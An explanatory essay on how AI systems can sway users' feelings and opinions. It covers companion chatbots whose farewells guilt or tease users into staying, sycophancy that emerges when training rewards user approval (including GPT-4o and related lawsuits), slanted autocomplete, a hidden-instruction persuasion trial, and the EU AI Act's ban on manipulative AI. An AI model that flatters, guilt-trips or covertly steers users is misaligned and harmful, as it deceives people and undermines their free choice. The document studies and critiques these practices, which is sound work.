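All five messages kept people longer than the plain farewell did. The paper reports an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages people sent, a figure that is so large because people who got a plain farewell hardly wrote anything. The most effective tactic kept people 82 seconds longer. Some of this gain arises because Jessie answers only when the user writes, so anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to send another message.

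Many of the people who stayed were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the user wrote again after Jessie's message. In 75%, the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. Some reassured the chatbot or offered to talk later in the evening. The engagement figures include these second goodbyes, although the people sending them probably wouldn't consider them engagement.

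### Curiosity and anger

The researchers asked people how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. Those who had felt curious after the hint of something more tended to stay longer and write more. Those who had felt angry tended to write more messages and words but not to stay longer, which fits short retorts such as "weirdo". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra activity.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the hint and the plain farewell. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

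This makes it unlikely that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves more. It is weaker evidence that they stayed out of curiosity, because people described their feelings after they had stayed or left, and someone who stayed may infer that they must have been curious. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this inference. The curiosity questionnaire also included a question about whether people wanted to learn what the chatbot would say next, which is close to asking whether they wanted to continue.

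These messages are not subliminal, and people can recognize them as manipulative. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read and judged one of the exchanges. They considered all five messages more manipulative than a neutral ending. Those who read the needy or restraining messages were also more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. The hint of something more, which had kept people longest, did not make readers more inclined to do any of these things.

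A user cannot tell from one goodbye whether the app does this to everybody, because a single "one more thing" looks like part of that conversation. After the first experiment, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, and others who had taken part compared their own chatbots' farewells, calling them "clingy" and "possessive". People recognized the pattern when they could compare replies, as they had with GPT-4o.

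### How a model can learn a tactic nobody designed

A developer does not have to tell a model to flatter people. Suppose that training scores each reply with two signals, a main one for accuracy and helpfulness and another for users' approval:

total score = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × approval score

Here *w* is the weight on approval. Suppose also, to take invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.1, the honest reply's combined score is 0.86 and the flattering reply's is 0.72. If *w* is 0.5, the honest reply gets 0.70 and the flattering reply gets 0.80. Once *w* is above one third, the flattering reply scores higher and training makes such replies more likely, although neither signal measures flattery and the developer may have meant only to give users more of a say.

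*AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, from Georgetown University's law school, describes the result as a model that exploits "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving its answers. Such quirks can be large. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologize. If developers train on such ratings, the next model will flatter more. People who like it will return more often and give more approval, and the developer's figures will look better each time.

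A system rewarded for every extra minute of use would likewise favor "one more thing" over "take care", because the first held people for 98 seconds and the second for 16. It is unknown whether companion apps learned their farewells this way. De Freitas and colleagues mention training and developers' instructions as possible origins. The words may also come from other users. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and at least one of those apps, Character.ai, lets users create them, so a line about grabbing someone's arm may reflect a role that a user wrote. The contrast with Flourish suggests that developers can avoid these messages, but it doesn't show that the profit motive produced them, because Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in many ways.

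After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. Pulipaka and colleagues still found sycophancy in their tests of 2026 models.

### Comfort, choice and dependence

Warm replies comfort people. Friendlier versions of a model slightly improved users' moods in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that AI companions reduced loneliness. Many people seek out and pay for this kind of companionship. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, some users reacted with something like grief. An adult who knows that the friend is artificial and enjoys the conversation anyway is not obviously making a mistake, and a company that made every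 chatbot cold would take that enjoyment away. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion in April 2025 and said it would let users choose among several personalities.

This is a good defense of warmth, but not of everything that comes with it. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, the endorsement made people more stubborn, but the friendly voice did not, so a developer could keep the sympathy and still have the assistant mention the other person's side. Warmth may also make a model's answers less reliable, which few people consider when they choose a friendly setting. The farewell messages are even harder to defend as comfort, because people who stayed for the "one more thing" did not look forward to continuing any more than those who got a plain goodbye.

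Choice also protects people less when they grow attached. Some people in the same trial felt sadder when conversations ended, even as they came to like the model less. The grief over Replika can support either side, since it shows how much the companion meant to people and how much a company can hurt them by changing a product they rely on.

### Lawsuits over emotional harm

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and in some cases encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks.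 The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product.

These are allegations, and they come from fewer sources than the number of suits suggests. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out that the states coordinated, share lawyers, and filed complaints with long identical passages.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It cited parental controls and reminders to take breaks, conceded that no system can be perfect, and asked for rules that apply to the whole industry. It had also introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Most of these measures protect children and do less for adults like those in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who were 38 on average and preferred the model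 that flattered them.

MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes private suits alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". OpenAI has described much milder warnings, but those concerned the April 2025 update, about a year after the model's first release. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 states demanded records on ChatGPT's sycophancy and how it keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

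The eight states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable, but the company's account of April 2025 supports only part of that claim. OpenAI chose to reward the model for users' approval, had no release test for sycophancy, and released the model although some testers had doubts, but it did not set out to make the model flatter people. The records that the 42 states have requested may show whether OpenAI made similar choices after it knew what they could lead to.

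## Slanted wording, suggestions and gradual persuasion

Besides flattering users, an assistant can slant what it tells them about other subjects by choosing one wording over another, leaving out facts or suggesting what to write. The main experiments on these methods measured people's opinions, not their moods.

### Saving 200 people or losing 400

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. Some chose between two programs described in terms of lives saved. With Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others chose between two programs described in terms of deaths. With Program C, "400 people will die". Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die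 and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

Saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400, so C is the same program as A, and D is the same as B. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (600 × ⅓). Yet 72% of people chose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved, and only 22% did when they read about deaths, according to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*.

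This experiment has replicated well, unlike those with hostile sentences. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts the effect size (*d*) at about 0.60. The Many Labs project found the same figure, which selective reporting cannot have inflated because the project pooled all its replications. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found almost the same effect. But some later gaps were smaller than the original 50 percentage points. In *Online panels in social science research*, workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose the certain outcome 74% of the time in the first version and 41% in the second. About a quarter of these workers had seen the problem before, but this made no detectable difference to the effect.

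People in these experiments can read every word, but each normally sees only one version, so nothing shows them that their choice depends on the wording. They could correct for it by subtracting 200 from 600. *The Influence of Trait Emotion and Spatial Distance on Risky Choice* describes the two versions as having exactly the same content. The arithmetic is the same, but a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since the sentence doesn't mention the other 400. Some of the effect may therefore come from people understanding the facts differently.

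Framing by selective emphasis is harder to correct for. If an assistant describes Program B by emphasizing the chance of saving everybody and omits the larger chance of saving nobody, even a user who understands framing could miss the omission.

### Suggestions that finish the writer's sentence

A writing assistant can slant an argument while the user is still writing it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they stopped typing for three quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key.

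Hidden instructions made the suggestions favor social media for half of these people and criticize it for the other half. At first the model tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a reminder of the assigned position just before the writer's latest sentence.

Independent judges then rated the sentences and found that people with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, while people with the critical one were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions about as much in the opposite direction (*d* = 0.19). Since the two assistants had opposite effects, simply having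 an assistant cannot explain the results.

Laziness explains only part of the change in what people wrote. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions. The writing of people who finished in under 160 seconds matched the assistant's opinion most closely, but the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

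Few people noticed the slant. Among those who seemed to share the assistant's view, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", compared with 30% of those who seemed to hold the opposite view. Only 34% of the first group and 20% of the second said that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

The question about balance combines two questions, so someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided might still have agreed. Jakesch and colleagues also waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought before it, and the suggestions had already influenced those answers slightly. Like Bem and McConnell's students, some participants may have reported their new opinion as their old one.

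Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published two further experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions.

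On a five-point scale, people given the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a smaller effect. The arguments seem to have had more influence when they appeared while people were mid-sentence. But the model generated its suggestions as people typed, so those who got suggestions and those who read the list may not have seen the same arguments or read them with the same care.

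The second experiment addressed the problem of remembered opinions by asking 1,097 people for their views weeks before each wrote about one of four topics. According to Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), the AI's suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. The opinions of people who received these suggestions moved in the direction of the slant, while those of the control group did not change.

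Most participants again missed the slant. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, and mentioned three possibilities. People may have changed their opinions to match what they had written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may have inferred their opinions from their own text, much as Aucouturier's participants seemed to infer a mood from their own voices. Or arguments for one side may have come to mind more easily.

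About 30% of people in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions were also closer to the model's. This fits the last explanation best because they had only read the suggestions, though they may have put the same ideas in their own words. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers still do not understand in detail how suggestions bring new ideas into a person's writing.

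### Warnings that made no difference

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinion. The senior author, Mor Naaman, said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

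Published accounts differ on the content of the warnings. Cornell's press release describes a warning about bias, Scientific American describes one about misinformation, and Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference matters because readers wouldn't learn from a notice about mistakes that the suggestions favor one side.

Even a precise warning that the assistant was biased may do little to reduce its influence. Unlike the weather in Schwarz and Clore's telephone study, an argument about the death penalty is relevant to the judgment, whoever supplied it. A person who learns of the bias may still find the argument good, and may be right, but the warning doesn't give them the case for the other side.

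Telling people that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read persuasive messages about public policies. Labeling a message as written by an AI or a human expert didn't change how much it persuaded them, although most people believed the labels.

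### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The writing experiments assigned people a topic, but in ordinary use people choose their own, and a chatbot that keeps changing the subject is easy to catch. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made the news in May 2025 for adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a choice of two models (DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5), and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

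The researchers gave the chatbot used by 1,422 people a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody without conditions. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty. Another model checked for insertions that seemed forced, and the service deleted closing paragraphs that contained them. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 people in those groups to end the trial with a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and everyone else to discuss something unrelated. These conversations were part of the final survey, which 81% of each group answered.

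| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was "trying to persuade" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

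The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden argument, whose effect was so small that it barely passed the planned test of statistical significance. The 1-point shift in support could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points).

### Why the hidden argument did so little

Many people never received the hidden argument. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it comes up naturally in talk about work and money, and they expected nearly everyone to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then made the same changes for all groups, adding an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of people in the hidden-argument group had seen basic income mentioned at least once, but it came up in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

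The hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those additional people, the average effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the overall average but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so most of the gap must have other causes.

One explanation is that a passing remark is a weak argument. Another may be that the effect faded, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas someone might have read the hidden argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of encountering the argument was 0.14. But people chose what to talk about, so those with a recent opening may have differed from the others. Repetition did not seem to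 help. The third of people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as the bottom third, but it did not persuade them any more.

In a preliminary test, both models substantially changed people's minds about basic income in a single conversation. During the first four weeks, the researchers also paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot had a similar hidden instruction to be positive. This shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later.

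The paper concludes that a company would have to persuade users openly to have much effect. The social media result complicates this, because a hidden instruction had noticeably more effect when the topic was certain to come up. In the first experiment by Williams-Ceci's team, the suggestions moved people by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as much as the open conversation did in this paper, even though most people thought the suggestions were balanced. The topics and participants were different, so the similar size may be a coincidence. But hidden persuasion seems to depend heavily on whether the user has already raised the subject, for example by asking for help with an essay or a letter to a politician.

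Velez and colleagues agree that a chatbot has its best opportunities for influence when users raise politics, but point out that such conversations are rare. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and roughly 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

People in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. The rise in suspicion was nearly four times as large as the change in opinion, but at 0.13 points on a five-point scale, it was too small to suggest that most people worked out what was happening.

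Participants had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasion, which may have made them wary. Velez and colleagues cite work by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that models are less persuasive to people who see them as politically biased, and by Orchinik and Rand, who found that a brief lesson about AI helped people resist its political arguments. So other warnings may still work, even though those in the writing experiment failed. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might need to appear beside the suggestion.

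The trial also does not show what a more determined company could do. It covered one issue that few voters feel strongly about, and Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained. They used only a system prompt, though training a model to persuade can make it more effective. Because the first result was so small, they canceled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later.

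### Facts, style and personal details

The weak effect of a passing remark is consistent with earlier research on what makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) analyzed 76,977 responses from British adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to use one of eight approaches.

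Providing facts and evidence was the most effective approach, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences, both did worse than that simple instruction. Giving the model personal information, such as the person's age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

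*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people, including 56 elite debaters. The AI models were more persuasive by about 5 points. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

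The limit also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned, both by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell by 6 or 7 points. The test changed speed and length together, so it does not isolate the effect of the claims. But in a separate analysis, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

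The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and how much people thought the other side had made up was almost unrelated to how much it had. False claims can therefore influence even people who have read every word. These claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason the models persuade, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

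Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models also outperform standard campaign advertisements and that Claude models were the most persuasive. Such effects fade over time. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, people retained roughly 40% of the initial change. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

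What an AI claims appears to affect people's opinions more than how it sounds. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined conflicts also suggests this, since endorsement changed people's judgments and a friendly voice did not.

### What changed opinions imply about feelings

These experiments measured opinions, and a person can come to support a basic income without feeling any better or worse. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier work that comes closer to emotion, suggesting that when an assistant's suggestions are more positive or negative, the user's own text may become so too. But like Facebook's word counts, that shows what people expressed, not how they felt.

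In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. People's judgments of others' emotions can change without any change in their own mood.

In one of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people talked to Claude or a professional fundraiser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. People also rated Claude higher than the fundraisers for stirring their emotions, but they rated it higher on all seven qualities the researchers asked about, perhaps because they felt generally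 convinced. The researchers did not measure people's mood before and after the conversations.

A changed opinion can still lead to a feeling. If an assistant persuades a user that a colleague is taking advantage of them, the user will probably become angry, and a slanted account of their health or job prospects could cause worry. This follows from Russell's description of emotions as about something, but these experiments don't show how strong such feelings would be or how long they would last.

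The small result from the eight-week trial also doesn't put a limit on changes in mood. Its chatbot could only try to influence people when a conversation turned to money or work, whereas an assistant could affect mood through the tone of every reply. The emphasis on facts may not apply to mood either, because reading 37 checkable claims is unlikely to make someone feel better after a miserable day.

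## The European Union's ban on subliminal and manipulative AI

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use hidden or manipulative techniques to push people into seriously harmful decisions. The ban can apply to chatbots as well as flashed images. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect, gives the European Commission's interpretation and many examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

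### Four conditions

A practice is illegal under Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The aim or effect is to "materially distort" behavior. People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and so make one they would not otherwise have made.
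4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm.

The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as designed, or objectively aimed, to steer people in a way that undermines their free choice. Its examples include background sound or images that make users anxious, and messages tailored to someone's personal data or weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice in a scam. False information that a model generates by accident usually doesn't count as deceptive, provided that the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

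The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, although its text says "purposefully". The European Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate its responses more highly when it uses them. OpenAI gave an explanation similar to the second for why GPT-4o began flattering its users. However, "merely incidental" manipulation is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. This exemption should become harder to claim over time, because companies that have already seen approval ratings lead to flattery can hardly call further cases incidental.

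The third condition draws on EU consumer law, which bans business practices likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't. Authorities should normally consider the average person in the group a system targets, but they can consider a particular person if the system tailors its influence to individuals. They don't have to wait for the effect to occur. The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise without rest or water. If some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, the ban applies even though the company meant to keep them healthy.

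The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and passing discomfort do not count as significant. The European Commission recognizes that psychological harm can build up slowly and is harder to measure.

Persuasion remains legal if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge. Advertising is not manipulative in itself. Doctors may use subliminal techniques in treatment with the patient's explicit consent, and the guidelines also allow a language course to use them if its users know and agree.

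In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The European Commission considers this outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits are greater, and it doesn't mention consent. This is consistent with the harm condition, but it is harder to defend in a law that is supposed to protect people's autonomy, because it lets a company secretly change their habits for their own good.

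### The dispute over "subliminal"

The Act does not define "subliminal". In psychology, the word usually covers only stimuli that people don't notice, which Bermúdez and colleagues call the narrow definition. They cite an experiment in which vibrations in a car's seat and seatbelt indicated how much energy drivers were using. The drivers drove more efficiently, even those who reported no vibrations. When the Commission first proposed the Act, it gave the hypothetical example of an inaudible sound in a truck's cab that keeps the driver on the road for longer than is safe.

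The narrow definition tells companies fairly clearly what to avoid. It also fits the final wording of the law. The draft that Bermúdez and colleagues discussed banned only subliminal techniques, so a narrow definition would have left most manipulation legal. The final version also bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, an addition that would have been largely unnecessary if "subliminal" already covered every influence that people fail to understand. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

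But a ban limited to hidden stimuli would prohibit something that barely works. Replication Index cites an older meta-analysis that found a correlation of .059 between subliminal advertising and consumers' choices, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.12. It argues that a machine doesn't need such methods when it can flatter people, create urgency or choose which facts to stress in plain sight. Bermúdez and colleagues raise a practical problem: the same stimulus can be subliminal for one person and noticeable to another, or to the same person after a night's sleep.

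Proof would be difficult too. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that people who use a text chatbot are aware of the conversation, so it is hard to show that anything in it was subliminal. A court would also have to consider doubts about whether subliminal techniques work at all.

Bermúdez and colleagues propose a wide definition, under which a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or what it does to their decisions, values or beliefs. Their argument is based on autonomy. People often act in ways that don't match their values, and they can correct this only if they notice it. An influence they can't see or understand takes away that chance, even when the stimulus is obvious. One of their examples is a 2014 experiment in which changing the order of the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by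 more than 20%, while many participants noticed nothing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) supports the wide definition for much the same reason.

Cohen (2023) doubted that the concept could work at all. In her view, the main danger comes from systems that discover and exploit each person's weaknesses, and the proposed law was not designed to address them.

The obvious objection to the wide definition is that it covers ordinary advertising and even courtesy. Few people know how a jingle affects them or how a receptionist's smile changes their opinion of a hotel room. If Nisbett and Wilson were right that people seldom observe what causes their own judgments, nearly every successful influence has effects that its target does not notice.

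Bermúdez and colleagues reply that many AI systems, such as those that compress video, don't influence anyone's decisions. They add that a system that does influence decisions counts as subliminal only if it leaves people unaware predictably rather than occasionally, and that the law bans subliminal techniques only when they distort behavior in a harmful way.

The first two replies don't help with jingles and smiles, which have predictable effects and do influence decisions. They don't exempt chatbots either, since the paper counts systems that refine their messages through repeated A/B tests and personalization as likely to use subliminal techniques. Only the third reply meets the objection, by relying on the harm condition to separate manipulation from good manners. This is workable, but it makes the word "subliminal" nearly redundant. Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded,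 offered their definition mainly as a guide for designers. A broad definition does less damage there than in law, because checking a harmless feature takes a designer little time, while a company that misjudges the law risks a large fine.

The European Commission adopted wording very close to the wide definition, covering a person who "remains unaware of such influence, how it works, or its effects". Yet most of its examples are narrow, such as flashed images, masked sounds and faint touches. Only two clearly go further: directing people's attention away from something, and altering their sense of time so that they become impatient or dependent. Another example, cues that are "entirely undetectable by the human senses", is hard to make sense of because such cues presumably could not influence anyone.

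The choice of definition matters less than it did in 2023, because a technique that isn't subliminal may still be manipulative. Under Recital 29, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, this includes cases where people know that a technique is subliminal. So a company can't avoid the ban just by showing that users could see what it was doing.

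### A wristband, a warmer assistant and a clingy companion

The four conditions give different results for three products like those in the earlier experiments. These results are predictions about how an authority might apply the law.

| | Calming wristband its owner chose | Assistant made warmer without notice | Companion app that discourages leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique? | Perhaps, if it passes off a false heartbeat as real | Perhaps, under the wide definition | Probably, as manipulation |
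| Distorted decision? | Normally no | Sometimes, if warmth brings agreement or errors | Doubtful for one goodbye, possible over months |
| Significant harm? | Normally no | In rare cases | Only if serious harm such as dependence is likely |
| Likely result | Legal | Usually legal | Depends on the effect on users |

The doppel wristband may not be an AI system under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. It beats at a fraction of the resting heart rate that its owner selects. Even if the maker added a model that learned when the wearer was tense and started the pulse by itself, the wearer could still feel the pulse and would have bought the device to become calmer, like the student who agrees to a subliminal language course. A watch that presents an invented heartbeat as the wearer's own is more doubtful, because the wearer doesn't know how it works and the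 information is false, but feeling calmer before a speech is neither a distorted decision nor a harm.

That could change in two ways. A wearer who trusts a false slow pulse might put off seeing a doctor, a harmful decision based on misleading information that the maker could foresee. Or an employer might give the wristbands to exhausted drivers to keep them working, which would closely resemble the Commission's truck example.

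Users can read every word the assistant writes, so a warmer tone isn't subliminal in the narrow sense. It may be subliminal in the wide sense, since users don't know that the company has changed the tone or how the change affects them. Whether the change is manipulative depends on what the company was trying to do, or what the training rewarded. A company that makes its assistant kinder because users find it curt is not obviously undermining their free choice.

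An assistant's warmth matters most to the third condition when it comes with agreement or mistakes, since a friendly tone alone did not sway people in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Even when such an assistant leads someone to refuse to apologize after a quarrel, the harm is rarely significant. But a friendlier assistant could well cause significant harm by confirming a patient's plan to stop taking medicine, and a company that knew of this risk and did nothing would have trouble calling the harm incidental.

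The companion app comes closest to a banned practice. Its message "Please don't leave, I need you!" appeals to guilt, and software may have no such need, so the message could count as deceptive as well as manipulative. The ban can apply even if users recognize the tactic, as long as they can't resist it. But even the most effective message tested by De Freitas and colleagues delayed people only briefly. It would be hard to call that delay a significant harm, or to show that those people could no longer make an informed decision.

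Sending the same message every night for a year might do more harm than sending it once. In one of its examples of psychological harm, the European Commission describes a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with addiction-like behavior and a risk of suicide. Another example, which the Commission places outside the ban, is a companion whose humanlike design keeps users more engaged but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The two apps could have the same features, so an authority would need to know what happens to people who use them for months, and experiments that cover only the minutes after one goodbye can't show this.

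A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It requires proof that the system distorted behavior and made significant harm likely, but not that it impaired an informed decision. The European Commission mentions children's attachment to systems that simulate emotions. It doesn't count loneliness as a social or economic situation, since anyone can be lonely, but says that exploiting loneliness could still violate Article 5(1)(a). This matters for companion apps because many of their users are presumably lonely adults.

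### When only a mood changes

None of the conditions in Article 5(1)(a) is about feelings. Suppose an assistant makes a million people gloomier for a month without changing their decisions. Their gloom might count as psychological harm, but the wording of the ban does not seem to cover it, because the harm has to come from a distorted decision.

The European Commission's examples follow the same logic. Background sounds that make users anxious are a problem when the anxiety changes their behavior enough to cause significant harm. A music service may infer listeners' moods and choose songs to match, because people are only listening to music, provided it avoids playing too many depressing songs. However, the Commission counts forming opinions and beliefs as part of the decision-making that a system can distort. An assistant that gradually persuades someone that life is hopeless changes their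 beliefs as well as their mood, so the ban could arguably apply.

Small effects don't violate the ban just because they reach many people. The number of people affected is relevant, but the European Commission also expects the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". An effect as small as the one in Facebook's 2012 experiment might matter for public health, but it would fall far short of the legal test.

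There are good reasons for requiring that a technique affect a decision and cause harm. Almost everything a person reads affects their mood a little, so a law against unnoticed changes in mood would apply to sad novels, and to cheerful shop assistants too. But these requirements also allow a company to make its users feel slightly worse, or slightly more attached, without breaking this law, and the users may never find out.

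### Fines and enforcement in late 2026

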